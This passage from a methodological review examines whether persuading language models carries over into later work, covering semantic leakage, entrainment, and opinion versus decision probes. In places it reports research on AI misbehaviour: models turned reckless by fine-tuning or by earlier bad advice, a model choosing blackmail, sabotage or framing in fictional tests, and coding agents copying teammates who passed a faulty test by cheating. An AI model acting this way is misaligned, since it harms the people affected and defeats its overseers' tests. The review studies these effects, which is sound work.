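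To check whether shorter contexts explained the improvement, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the score by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068, so the improvement depended on the content of the replies rather than their length. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which are much newer than the models Jeong and colleagues used.

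Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where revealing the task gradually had hurt the result. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements changed nothing. These replies were about the task itself, so they probably had more influence than a few sentences about tenure would have on a coding problem. Still, agents in the persuasion and neutral arms wrote different replies before they started work, and matching the length of the two conversations doesn't remove that difference.

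Jeong and colleagues say that the neutral arm is not meant to eliminate all effects of context. They argue that persuasion has a distinct effect because it changes agents' behavior in a different pattern than a neutral conversation does. After a neutral conversation, agents differed greatly from C0 in how similar their search queries were to each other and in *tool drift*, a measure of how far their tool use departs from the baseline. After persuasion, they were close to C0 on both measures.

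The paper's figures for these two measures conflict. Its averages for tool drift are 128.0 in C0 and 104.7 in C1, a fall of 23.3, but its table of differences gives a rise of 47.2. The figures for query similarity don't match either, though those for the four measures in the table above do. Even if the pattern is correct, it means that the neutral conversation disturbed these aspects of the agents' work more than the persuasion did. Two conversations can have different effects without a stance causing either effect.

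### Did it matter whether the agent was persuaded?

If the stance caused the changes, they should be larger in runs where the agent adopted it. All the agents in the persuasion arm read an argument and went through the commitment routine, but about a third did not adopt the new stance. Comparing the two groups avoids having to choose a neutral conversation.

Persuaded and unpersuaded agents did almost the same amount of web research. On average, persuaded agents took 94.8 seconds and unpersuaded ones 97.9, compared with 83.1 in C0. Persuaded agents made 3.19 searches and unpersuaded ones 3.02, compared with 2.51 in C0, and they visited 5.28 and 5.18 pages, compared with 4.62. Both groups therefore exceeded C0 by similar amounts. On the assumptions used for the table, the 95% interval for the difference in time between the two groups runs from about −14 to +8 seconds, so the stance could still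 have a modest effect in either direction.

In coding, Jeong and colleagues combined time and number of revisions into a score from 0 to 1. Persuaded and unpersuaded runs differed by −0.022 to +0.031 depending on the model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They also found no significant differences in a score for the pattern of edits or in any of their three summary scores for web research. The models differed widely in how readily they changed their stances, but this did not help predict how much their work would change, though three models are too few to rule out a relationship.

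A second experiment used moral judgments instead of policy claims. The agent judged whether someone could jump the queue at a deli, either to refill a cup of tap water or to join a spouse who was already ordering. The experimenters tried to reverse its judgment, then gave it a web research task. Agents made 3.86 searches on average with no added conversation, 5.32 if they changed their judgment, and 7.23 if they kept it, so the increase was largest in agents that had not adopted the new stance.

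Jeong and colleagues suggest that persuasion on moral questions may widen the gap between the two groups. But adopting a stance can't explain why the agents that rejected it changed more. Perhaps refusing to commit makes an agent's conversation more conflicted, and this affects its later work.

None of these comparisons is randomised, because the experimenters could assign an argument but not whether it persuaded the model. The persuaded runs therefore contain a larger share of easily persuaded models and easily accepted claims. For example, if llama-3.1-8b is easy to persuade and finishes quickly, this imbalance could hide an effect of the stance or create a false one.

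This also complicates the best evidence for a stance effect. A separate model, gpt-5-mini, graded the final research reports from 1 to 5. Compared with C0, the overall grade fell by 0.20 for persuaded agents and 0.10 for unpersuaded ones. On the long tasks, it fell by 0.12 for persuaded agents and 0.00 for unpersuaded ones. The drop was about a tenth of a point larger for persuaded agents in both settings, which is some reason to take the gap seriously. But the paper gives no intervals for it, and a different mix of models in the two groups could produce a gap that small.

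### Do opposite effects cancel out?

Jeong and colleagues think the small averages hide real effects. Each agent had a short description of its manner, such as "polite, structured, and efficient in reasoning", and the effects varied with it. For gpt-4.1-nano, the difference in breadth of research between persuaded and unpersuaded runs ranged from −1.08 under one description to +0.73 under another. If persuasion makes some agents search more widely and others more narrowly, the average could be near zero even though every agent changed.

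That is possible, but noise also produces large positive and negative differences when researchers split their data into small groups. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could repeat the experiment and check whether the same descriptions led to shifts in the same directions.

The paper also measures, for a fixed task and claim, what fraction of repeated runs moved in the same direction from the baseline, and finds averages from 0.72 to 0.79. Some agreement is inevitable. If the figure is the share of runs on the more common side, three coin flips would average 0.75 and five would average 0.69. Runs that moved consistently away from C0 might also be responding to the added conversation, whatever its topic.

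### What if the agent is simply told what it believes?

The clearest result came from an experiment that used no persuasion. The experimenters instead told the agent, in the same message as the web research task, that it believed a claim, that it had seen the claim but did not believe it, or that it had formed no belief about it.

Agents told that they believed the claim made 3.18 searches on average, compared with 4.42 for those told that they disbelieved it and 4.35 for neutral agents. The difference between believing and disbelieving agents was −1.24 searches (95% interval −2.08 to −0.41), which would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six measures (p = 0.004). Believing agents also visited fewer pages than disbelieving ones, 4.38 against 5.24. The interval printed for this difference, −1.541 to −1.171, does not contain the estimate of −0.856, and its upper limit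 is probably a misprint for −0.171.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that a belief affects an agent's behaviour more when it is part of the agent's initial context than when the agent picks it up in conversation. They take this as a sign that a real shift in belief matters more than mere agreement.

A simpler explanation is that believing agents may have spent some of their effort trying to follow the message they received just before the task. It told them to act consistently with the belief and to let it influence how they framed issues and weighed tradeoffs, and they may have tried to do this even when the task was about quitting smoking. The disbelief message contained a similar instruction, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference. But the two messages were worded differently, so the results cannot distinguish an effect of the word "not" from an effect of belief.

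The disbelief result is also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the content of the stance. Someone who disbelieves that platforms should be liable for users' posts more or less believes the opposing claim in the pair, that they should not be. That stance is just as definite, yet disbelieving agents searched about as much as neutral ones. An explanation based on content would have to account for why accepting a claim reduces searching while rejecting it does not, on subjects as different as tenure and Mars.

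The direction also doesn't match what happened after persuasion. In a check of whether it mattered which model wrote the arguments, gpt-4.1-nano made more searches when persuaded than when not: 5.32 against 3.25 with one model's arguments, and 3.34 against 1.84 with another's. If belief reduces searching, persuaded agents should have searched less, so the two experiments may be measuring different things.

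### How far do the results reach?

The agents ran on three small models from 2024 and 2025, and each kind of work had only five tasks, so an odd feature of one research topic could affect a fifth of the web results. Larger and newer models would probably follow the browsing instructions better, which would make the number of websites a more useful measure. But they might be no less sensitive to earlier conversation. Li and colleagues found that models that did better when given a whole task at once were not necessarily more robust when given it over several turns.

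Jeong and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because one sentence of argument is weak persuasion. Stronger or repeated arguments might well have larger effects. But they would also lengthen the context, so a larger shift on a no-link probe would still have at least two explanations. The experimenters used a sentence-similarity check to confirm that the claims and tasks overlap little in meaning, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct.

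On current evidence, the added conversation explains the web research results better than the stance does. Agents' behavior changed whether or not they adopted the new position, and it also changed after a neutral conversation. The direction of the change depended on the control and on the length of the task. The stance could still have a small effect, and the reports' grades are the best reason to suspect one.

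The paired claims offer a way to look for an effect of the stance's content. When agents began on different sides of a question, the experiment tried to persuade them in opposite directions, so researchers could compare the two groups within the same model and task. If agents persuaded to support tenure searched the web differently from agents persuaded to oppose it, the content of the stance would be a much more plausible cause, although researchers would still have to explain why views on tenure affect web searches.

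## Do probes that resemble the persuasion inflate carryover?

No stance predicted the results of the web searches and programming problems that Jeong and colleagues used. A probe closer to the persuasion topic solves that problem, but the closer it is, the more ways the earlier conversation can change the answer independently of the stance.

A probe can resemble the persuasion in subject, as when a question about another internet law follows an argument about online privacy. It can also have a similar format, which here means the form of the answer, the role the model plays and the kind of task. Experimenters can vary the two separately. For example, a model that has just rated a claim about privacy from 0 to 100 could rate a helmet law on the same scale, which changes only the subject.

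Resemblance in format and resemblance in subject have each increased measured carryover in experiments. In the most direct comparison, format mattered far more than subject. But these experiments used stray sentences, examples and extra training rather than persuasion, so they show what could go wrong in a persuasion study but not how often it does.

### Irrelevant subjects that turn up in answers

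*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *semantic leakage* for answers whose meaning shifts towards that of irrelevant words in the prompt. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat but people don't.

Each test prompt had a matching control prompt that left out the irrelevant idea. In this case, the idea was "koalas" and the control prompt was "His favorite food is". Software measured how close in meaning each completion was to the idea. A pair scores 1 if the test completion is closer, 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The *leak rate* is the average score, as a percentage.

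Suppose the control completion is "pizza", and the software gives "eucalyptus leaves" a similarity to "koalas" of 0.6 and "pizza" 0.2 (invented figures). The pair scores 1. If the test completion is closer in seven of ten repetitions, the control is closer in two and one is a tie, the leak rate is 75%. With no leakage, either completion would be equally likely to be closer, so the rate would be 50%. A rate of 75% is therefore what you would get if half of the answers always leaked and the other half split evenly, not if three quarters leaked.

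Gonen and colleagues tested 109 prompts on 13 GPT and Llama models. The average leak rate ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. The leak rate doesn't show how large the increase in similarity is, and it counts some harmless repetition as leakage. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) gives the example of a model that reads about a house painted green and then mentions a "green house". This raises the leak rate, although the model is only referring back to the house. One of the four small models that Smilga tested had a high rate mostly because it repeated phrases from the prompt.

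A model that offers eucalyptus to a koala lover might be making a bad guess about that person's tastes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by running nine models on 246 prompts that gave the irrelevant preference to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked more than chance, and four leaked more with two people than with one. A guess about Michael's tastes can't explain that, because the prompt gives no information about him.

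In a second experiment, the models guessed a person's gender. The person shopped at a cosmetics store in some prompts and only walked past one in others. When the person only came across something stereotypically female, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% with a generic control sentence. Across all 124 stereotyped places, jobs and activities, coming across the thing shifted answers 73% as much as engaging with it.

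Similarly, words such as "surveillance" and "fines" in an argument about privacy could shift a model's answer about platform liability towards whatever the model associates with those words. But the prompts in these experiments were a sentence or two long, and eight of the nine models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a long conversation, other material could dilute the effect of any one word. A persuasive conversation mostly stays on one topic, though, so its words might reinforce one another.

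### Why earlier words come back

One likely cause is *contextual entrainment*, in which a word becomes more probable because it appeared earlier in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a sentence or a single random word before a factual question and measured how the probabilities of possible answers changed. Putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Probabilities could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but they typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so most of these words were still very unlikely answers.

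The effect depends on a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the next word. Adding an irrelevant sentence to questions about capital cities raised the distracting word's average rank among Llama-3.1-8B's possible next words from about 1,757th to about 38th. When Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads, the word fell to about 1,290th. The correct answer stayed in first place throughout.

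Entrainment alone should therefore rarely overturn an answer the model is sure of. It should matter more when several answers are plausible, which is common with opinions. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied competition between answers by telling a model that the capital of Japan is Tokyo and then asking for the capital of China. In about three quarters of their test cases, a true but irrelevant sentence clearly weakened the model's preference for the right answer over the distracting one. The average drop in those cases corresponds to a roughly 47-fold fall in the odds of the right answer against the distracting one.

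The mechanism behind priming seems to be partly shared across subjects, so a change of subject won't necessarily disable it. Niu and colleagues had found mostly different heads for different kinds of fact, such as capitals and currencies. But Zheng and Shi found that switching off a set of heads chosen from a mixture of 19 kinds of relation worked about as well as switching off a set chosen for the relation being tested.

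Removing words that the probe shares with the persuasion should reduce the inflation, though perhaps less with large models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a sentence in the prompt raises the probability that a model will produce the same sentence. The average probability of each token rose about 50-fold in the smallest Qwen3 model but only 29-fold in the largest they tested. A favourable opinion on one question also made a favourable answer to a different question more likely, and this effect grew with model size, from about 6% per token to about 31%. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models are better at picking up a text's topic and style, which can affect an answer that shares few words with it.

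### Carrying on in the same direction

Liu and Chu also tested whether an unrelated opinion could reverse a model's own opinion. They took questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and put an unrelated statement before each one. For example, a statement about preferring neighbours who share one's language came before a question about the importance of family. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the question alone.

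| Answer with no earlier statement | Stayed the same after an unrelated favourable statement | Stayed the same after an unrelated unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| Unfavourable | 54.9% | 63.6% |

In both rows, an answer was 8.7 percentage points more likely to stay the same if the unrelated statement pointed the same way. Nobody had argued for anything, and a view about neighbours gives no reason to value family more or less. The models seem to have carried over a tendency to answer favourably or unfavourably. This is a serious problem for persuasion studies, where the model often ends up agreeing or disagreeing with one claim and is then asked whether it agrees with another.

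The 8.7-point figure is an average over six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The unrelated statements came from only five survey questions, so the size of the effect could depend on those five. Many answers also changed when the statement pointed the same way, which means some of the instability is the disturbance that any added text can cause.

### The same bad advice in two formats

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, kept the content of a conversation fixed and changed its format. They gave a model eight examples of bad advice on a narrow subject, either risky finance or extreme sports, and presented them either as the model's own earlier answers or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them about other subjects, such as philosophy or what it would wish for. Another model judged whether each answer was *misaligned*,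 which here means harmful or reckless.

The experimenters repeated this with ten different sets of eight examples for each subject. They also separately analysed the 35 questions left after removing any close to finance, physical risk, medicine, illegal acts or vulnerable people. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Subject of the advice | Questions | Misaligned answers: own behaviour | Misaligned answers: documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
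|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 (14.9 to 41.4) |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |
| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 (17.7 to 43.1) |

Removing the related questions reduced the gap by only 2.6 points for finance and 1.6 for sports. These reductions understate the effect of subject because the 35 unrelated questions are also part of the full set of 64. The published figures imply a gap of about 33 points on the 29 removed questions for both subjects. That is about 6 points larger than the gap on the unrelated questions for finance and 3 or 4 points larger for sports, differences well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The change from documents to the model's own behaviour added about 30 points.

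Human raters who didn't know how the model had seen the advice reached similar conclusions on a sample of 320 answers. They judged 31.3% of answers misaligned when the financial advice had appeared as the model's own behaviour, and none when it had appeared in documents.

"Format" means more than layout here. When Liu and colleagues kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the answers as examples to avoid, or as reports of other people's cases, at most 0.8% of the later answers were misaligned. The later answers depended on whether the model treated the earlier ones as behaviour to continue. A probe that looks like the next item in the same series makes the model more likely to continue that behaviour, whatever the probe's subject.

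The model picked up a reckless manner from examples, and that manner carried over rather than a position. Nobody tried to change its mind about finance or sport. A persuasive argument is in some ways more like the documents, which had almost no effect on unrelated questions. But Slocum and colleagues found that facts a model had only read in its prompt affected its answers to questions several steps removed from those facts, so the effects of reading alone can carry over.

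The result is more clearly relevant to Jeong and colleagues' commitment routine, which leaves an example of the model's own behaviour in the context just before the probe. Leaving out the routine in some runs would show how much of the carryover depends on it.

The effect also varies by model. Liu and colleagues found clear gaps in Gemini and in xAI's Grok 4.1, but none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Researchers can't rely on an estimate of the format effect from a different model, even a recent one.

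### When the probe looks like the training

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* varies the earlier material and keeps the probe questions the same. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) changed the probe instead. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the researchers gave the same questions a nautical theme, so that a boring road trip became a boring fishing trip, some answers were misaligned. They report rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% for three such questions.

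The format test used models trained on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when most of the mixture was insecure code. When asked to lay out its answers to the same questions like code, a GPT-4o model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were at most 2.1% on standard questions and 31.2% with the code layout. The format effect is again much larger than the subject effect, but the two were measured on models with different training, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

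Dubiński and colleagues regard the standard questions as misleading, rather than the higher rates as inflated, because those questions made an unsafe model look safe. This is right for a safety test, since a model that misbehaves only when it writes code can still harm someone who asks for code. But the higher rate is an inflated estimate of how often the model will misbehave in other settings, which is what a transfer probe is normally meant to predict.

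Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* when they tried to improve a model's behaviour. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 situations similar to the tests, in which an assistant behaved well, and the rate fell to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the training material also explained its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that material.

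Yet training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. The researchers also tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These are much less like the test, because the assistant isn't the one tempted to do wrong. Training on a set of these about one twenty-eighth the size gave the same improvement on the test and better results on the audit. The test score alone therefore didn't show whether the change was narrow or broad. In a persuasion study, a probe close to the topic could likewise give the same result whether the model has adopted a general view or has only learned what to say about privacy.

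### How new is a new task?

Claims that behaviour carries over to new tasks depend on what counts as new. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from their teammates. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test. Some agents could see a record in which a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work.

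The agents then worked on a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. Each group had 84 conversations. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the 38-point difference is roughly 24 to 52 points.

But the second problem came from the same set of programming problems as the first and had the same kind of faulty test. The agent also had the same role, tools, answer format and rule against cheating. Only the particular problem was new, so this was a near probe in both subject and format. Vaid acknowledges that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and leaves other kinds of work to future research. The result doesn't show that an agent that learns to cheat on code will also cheat at bookkeeping.

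The effect also depended heavily on the conversation. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The notes passed on information about the first problem but apparently not much of the habit. In larger networks of 256 agents, where no work was labeled "accepted", all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, which may be partly because the label was missing.

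One of Vaid's comparisons shows an effect that shared words can't explain. Agents saw the same cheat in every condition, but in some the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The note reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Because the code was identical, the agents must have responded to the information about it. Persuasion researchers could use this design by keeping the argument word for word and changing only what the model is told about it, for instance by presenting it in some runs as a text to proofread.

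### Splitting a near-probe shift into its parts

A researcher who has to use a near probe can estimate how much of the shift comes from resemblance. In an invented example, an argument leads a model to give a low rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, to the claim that governments must do more to protect online privacy. The model then uses the same scale to rate a law that makes platforms liable for users' posts. As before, if the stance carries over, the model should support this law less.

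The experimenter runs five conditions, with 100 runs in each.

| Earlier conversation | What it has in common with the persuasion | Mean rating of the liability law |
|---|---|---|
| A cookie recipe | Length only | 60 |
| A description of how online tracking works, with no position | Subject | 55 |
| An argument that leads the model to give a low rating to a claim about museum labels | Format | 56 |
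| An argument that leads the model to give a low rating to using icons in privacy notices | Subject and format | 48 |
| The argument about the government's role in privacy | Subject, format and the linked stance | 42 |

Carryover is 60 − 42, or 18 points. With the description of tracking, the difference is 60 − 55, or 5 points, which estimates the effect of subject overlap without persuasion. With the argument about museum labels, the difference is 60 − 56, or 4 points, which estimates the effect of format, including any general readiness to give way or give low ratings.

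The argument about icons has both kinds of resemblance, but a view on icons gives no reason to favour or oppose platform liability. It lowers the rating by 12 points, which is 3 more than the separate effects of subject and format add up to. The remaining difference, 48 − 42, is the estimate of stance transfer:

$$18 = \underbrace{5}_{\text{subject}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{subject and format combined}} + \underbrace{6}_{\text{stance transfer}}$$

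Without the argument about icons, the experimenter would probably subtract 5 and 4 from 18 and attribute 9 points to the stance, when the correct figure is 6. The error could be far larger in practice. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model gave misaligned answers at most 1.4% of the time when it saw bad advice without being invited to continue it, and never when it was invited to continue safe advice. When it was invited to continue bad advice, it gave misaligned answers 54.3% of the time. Subtracting the separate effects would leave about 53 points, even though no stance was involved.

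The comparison with icons is also more precise. With the same standard deviation of 20 as in the helmet example, the 6-point estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 11.5. The 9-point estimate uses four means instead of two, so its interval is wider, from about 1 to 17. An experimenter who can run only two conditions should therefore choose the arguments about icons and about the government's role. The other three conditions show where the rest of the carryover comes from.

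Both controls, the description of tracking and the argument about icons, should be checked to confirm that they leave the model's view of the government's role unchanged. The argument about icons should also persuade the model about as often as the main argument does, because otherwise the two groups differ in how often the model was persuaded.

Even then, the 6 points may include some priming. Governments and responsibility come up in both the main argument and a question about liability, but probably not in an argument about icons. These controls also don't rule out consistency with the model's earlier statement as an explanation.

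Moving the probe to helmet laws would remove most of the subject overlap, and with it most of the combined effect. It would not remove the 4 points due to format if the model still answered on the same scale. To remove those points, researchers could ask for a different kind of answer or reverse the wording in half the runs. In the reversed runs, the model would rate a proposal to repeal the helmet law, and the stance would predict a higher rating. A general tendency to give ratings 4 points lower would then add 4 points to carryover under one wording and subtract 4 under the other, so averaging the two would cancel it.

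## Should the probe ask for an opinion or a decision?

Asking for a different kind of answer can remove a format effect, but it may also change how strongly the stance affects the answer. An *opinion probe* is a question about the model's view, while a *decision probe* is a task in which the model must choose or act. A model with an induced stance against compulsory helmets might rate a helmet law poorly but still fund its enforcement when given the role of managing a road-safety budget. Both probes are about helmets, so subject distance can't explain the difference.

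Geng and colleagues published one moral dilemma as both an opinion question and a decision question. In it, some street artists plan a loud performance about surveillance. They have a general permit but not the extra permits for amplified sound and projections, and the neighbours have complained about noise.

| Form | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of opinion | Should the city allow the performance, with monitoring, despite the missing permits? | Yes or no |
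| Rating | How far do you agree that it should? | 0 to 100 |
| Decision | You are the city official reviewing the event. What would you decide? | Allow it with monitoring, make the artists scale it down, or halt it until the permits arrive |

The decision question also gives the model a role and a third option. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then sorted each decision into support or opposition, so a compromise had to count as one or the other. In the published example, the model approved the performance but set a decibel cap, a daytime slot and a right to cut the amplification. GPT-5-mini counted this as support, although it comes close to making the artists scale down. To isolate the effect of the answer's form, an experimenter could give the model the same role and three options each time, and ask it either to say which option is best or to issue the decision with a tool.

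### When do attitudes predict behaviour?

Psychologists have found that people's stated attitudes can be poor guides to what they do. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study by Corey that found a correlation of only 0.02 between scores on an established attitude scale and behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. One explanation is that researchers often used a very general attitude, such as a person's view of religion, to predict a specific act, such as going to church.

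After reviewing research on attitudes and behaviour, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) proposed in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* that an attitude and a behaviour each have a target, an action, a context and a time, and that the two are strongly related only if at least the target and the action match. For example, Macmillan's textbook figure *Predicting Behavior* shows that women's use of the contraceptive pill in 1979 was unrelated to their general attitudes to birth control but correlated with their attitudes to taking the pill.

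The rule also implies that a broad attitude needs a broad measure of behaviour. *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure* describes a field experiment in which researchers measured the environmental attitudes of 44 town residents, then gave them various chances to act on those attitudes over eight months. Attitudes predicted single acts only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.29. The researchers therefore combined the acts into one index about as broad as the attitude.

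A decision probe on an unrelated topic almost inevitably breaks the matching rule. If the stance is about who should protect people's data and the decision is about motorcyclists, the target, the action and the context all differ. An unchanged decision is then weak evidence that the stance didn't carry over to other topics. Combining several decisions on different subjects into one score would test a broad stance more fairly than any single decision.

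However, the rule is about which people act in line with their attitudes, whereas carryover is a difference between group averages. Persuasion could move the average opinion and the average decision by very different amounts even when people's opinions and decisions match closely. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade some of them to support and sign real petitions, while a control group had a neutral conversation with an AI model. In the second of two studies, persuasion raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations.

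The versions of the conversation that moved opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79), so a moderate relation is still possible. A more telling result is that packing the conversation with facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

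Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. If models behave similarly, an experimenter who picks the argument that most shifts stated opinions could pick one that does little to change decisions.

### Opinions and decisions after four kinds of conversation

Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions and decisions before and after four activities. In debates, two models argued for opposite sides. In persuasion, one model tried to convince another over ten rounds using a single technique: information, values, social norms, empathy or endorsements from high-status people. The questions for these two activities were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another had refused on safety grounds.

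For the reading activity, a model read up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political texts, such as Marx's *Capital* or Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. For the research activity, it searched the web for material about the text. The experimenters then asked it about political topics such as gun control and the death penalty. The table gives the percentage of opinions that changed, then the percentage of decisions that changed.

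| Model | Debate | Persuasion (information) | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
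| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Opinions are not always easier to change than decisions. Persuasion changed GPT-5's opinions much more often than its decisions, but it changed Claude's decisions more often than its opinions. After web research, decisions changed more often than opinions in five of the six models.

Geng and colleagues conclude that opinions and behaviour are correlated but not interchangeable. The totals don't show how often the two changed together on individual questions. If GPT-5's figures come from the same runs, both its opinion and its decision changed in between 16% and 43.3% of them. Under the same assumption, the overlap for Claude is between 0% and 27.2%.

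In the decision probes that followed reading and research, the model used tools. For immigration, it worked at a border checkpoint, where it could list applicants, inspect an application, and approve or deny entry. In the published example, the model denied entry to a French business traveller with no documents on file, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who opposed stricter controls would probably also turn away a traveller without documents, so a decision on the right subject can still be only weakly linked to the stance.

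The opinions and the tool choices may not cover the same topics. The percentages for individual texts are consistent with 51 topics for opinions but mostly with 39 for tool choices.

### How many changes were chance?

Geng and colleagues report no baseline for how often a model changes its answer when simply asked again, and such changes could be common. If a model picks one side 75% of the time, two independent answers will differ in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases, which is almost exactly how often Claude's decisions changed after persuasion. The experimenters also selected questions on which two models disagreed. These probably include many on which at least one model was undecided, which would make changes without persuasion more common.

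Some of the results look like chance. GPT-5's decisions changed in 40.0% to 43.9% of cases across debate and all five persuasion techniques, and Claude's changed in 36.7% to 43.9%. In these two models, the technique significantly affected opinions but not decisions (p = 0.98). Gemini's tool choices changed on 23% to 33% of topics, regardless of which of the 14 texts it had read.

But chance can't explain all of the changes. Grok's tool choices changed on about 10% of topics after it read Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and on 70% after it read Michael Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*. Reading also moved the models' opinions towards the politics of the text, which random changes would not do consistently. Reading therefore seems to have a real effect, on top of a chance rate that differs between models and that nobody measured.

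*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how confidence changes over a conversation, shows how to measure that rate. In one condition, the experimenters asked a question and followed it with four neutral requests to elaborate. In another, they asked the same question five times, each time in a fresh conversation. The second condition measures how much answers ordinarily vary, and only variation beyond that counts as drift. Persuasion experiments should use this baseline in addition to a neutral control.

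The neutral control would also help explain a result from Geng and colleagues, who varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. Opinions changed early and then levelled off, while decisions kept changing. Perhaps a stance needs more support before it affects what a model does, in which case a decision probe after a short argument could miss a stance that would show up later. But longer conversations also disturb a model more, which could produce the same curve, so telling the two explanations apart requires neutral conversations of each length.

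### What the masking test adds

Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of a text had changed the models' opinions. For each of ten political topics, they used software to find the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest in meaning to the topic and replaced them with a note that the content was redacted. They did this for six texts, with Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Hiding the sentences had no consistent effect. After conservative texts, Grok changed its opinion in 90% of cases both with the full text and with 200 sentences hidden. For DeepSeek, hiding 200 sentences lowered the rate from 16.7% to 6.7% after conservative texts but raised it from 10.0% to 27.8% after progressive ones. Each percentage is based on about 30 combinations of text and topic, so a few changed answers can change it a lot.

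Geng and colleagues conclude that the changes came from the general framing of the text rather than from what it said about the topic. If so, a general outlook can affect an answer without text on the particular subject, which would support using far probes. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a book's argument can survive the removal of 200 sentences, and the remaining words can still prime an answer. The test also covered only reading and only opinions, so it can't show why a persuaded model would choose a different tool.

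### Personas that changed self-reports but not behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a much wider gap between what models say and what they do. They gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then, in separate sessions, tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. Another measured sycophancy by whether a model switched to a user's view of a moral dilemma after seeing that the user disagreed with its first judgment. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that studies of people predict, which is about what chance would give.

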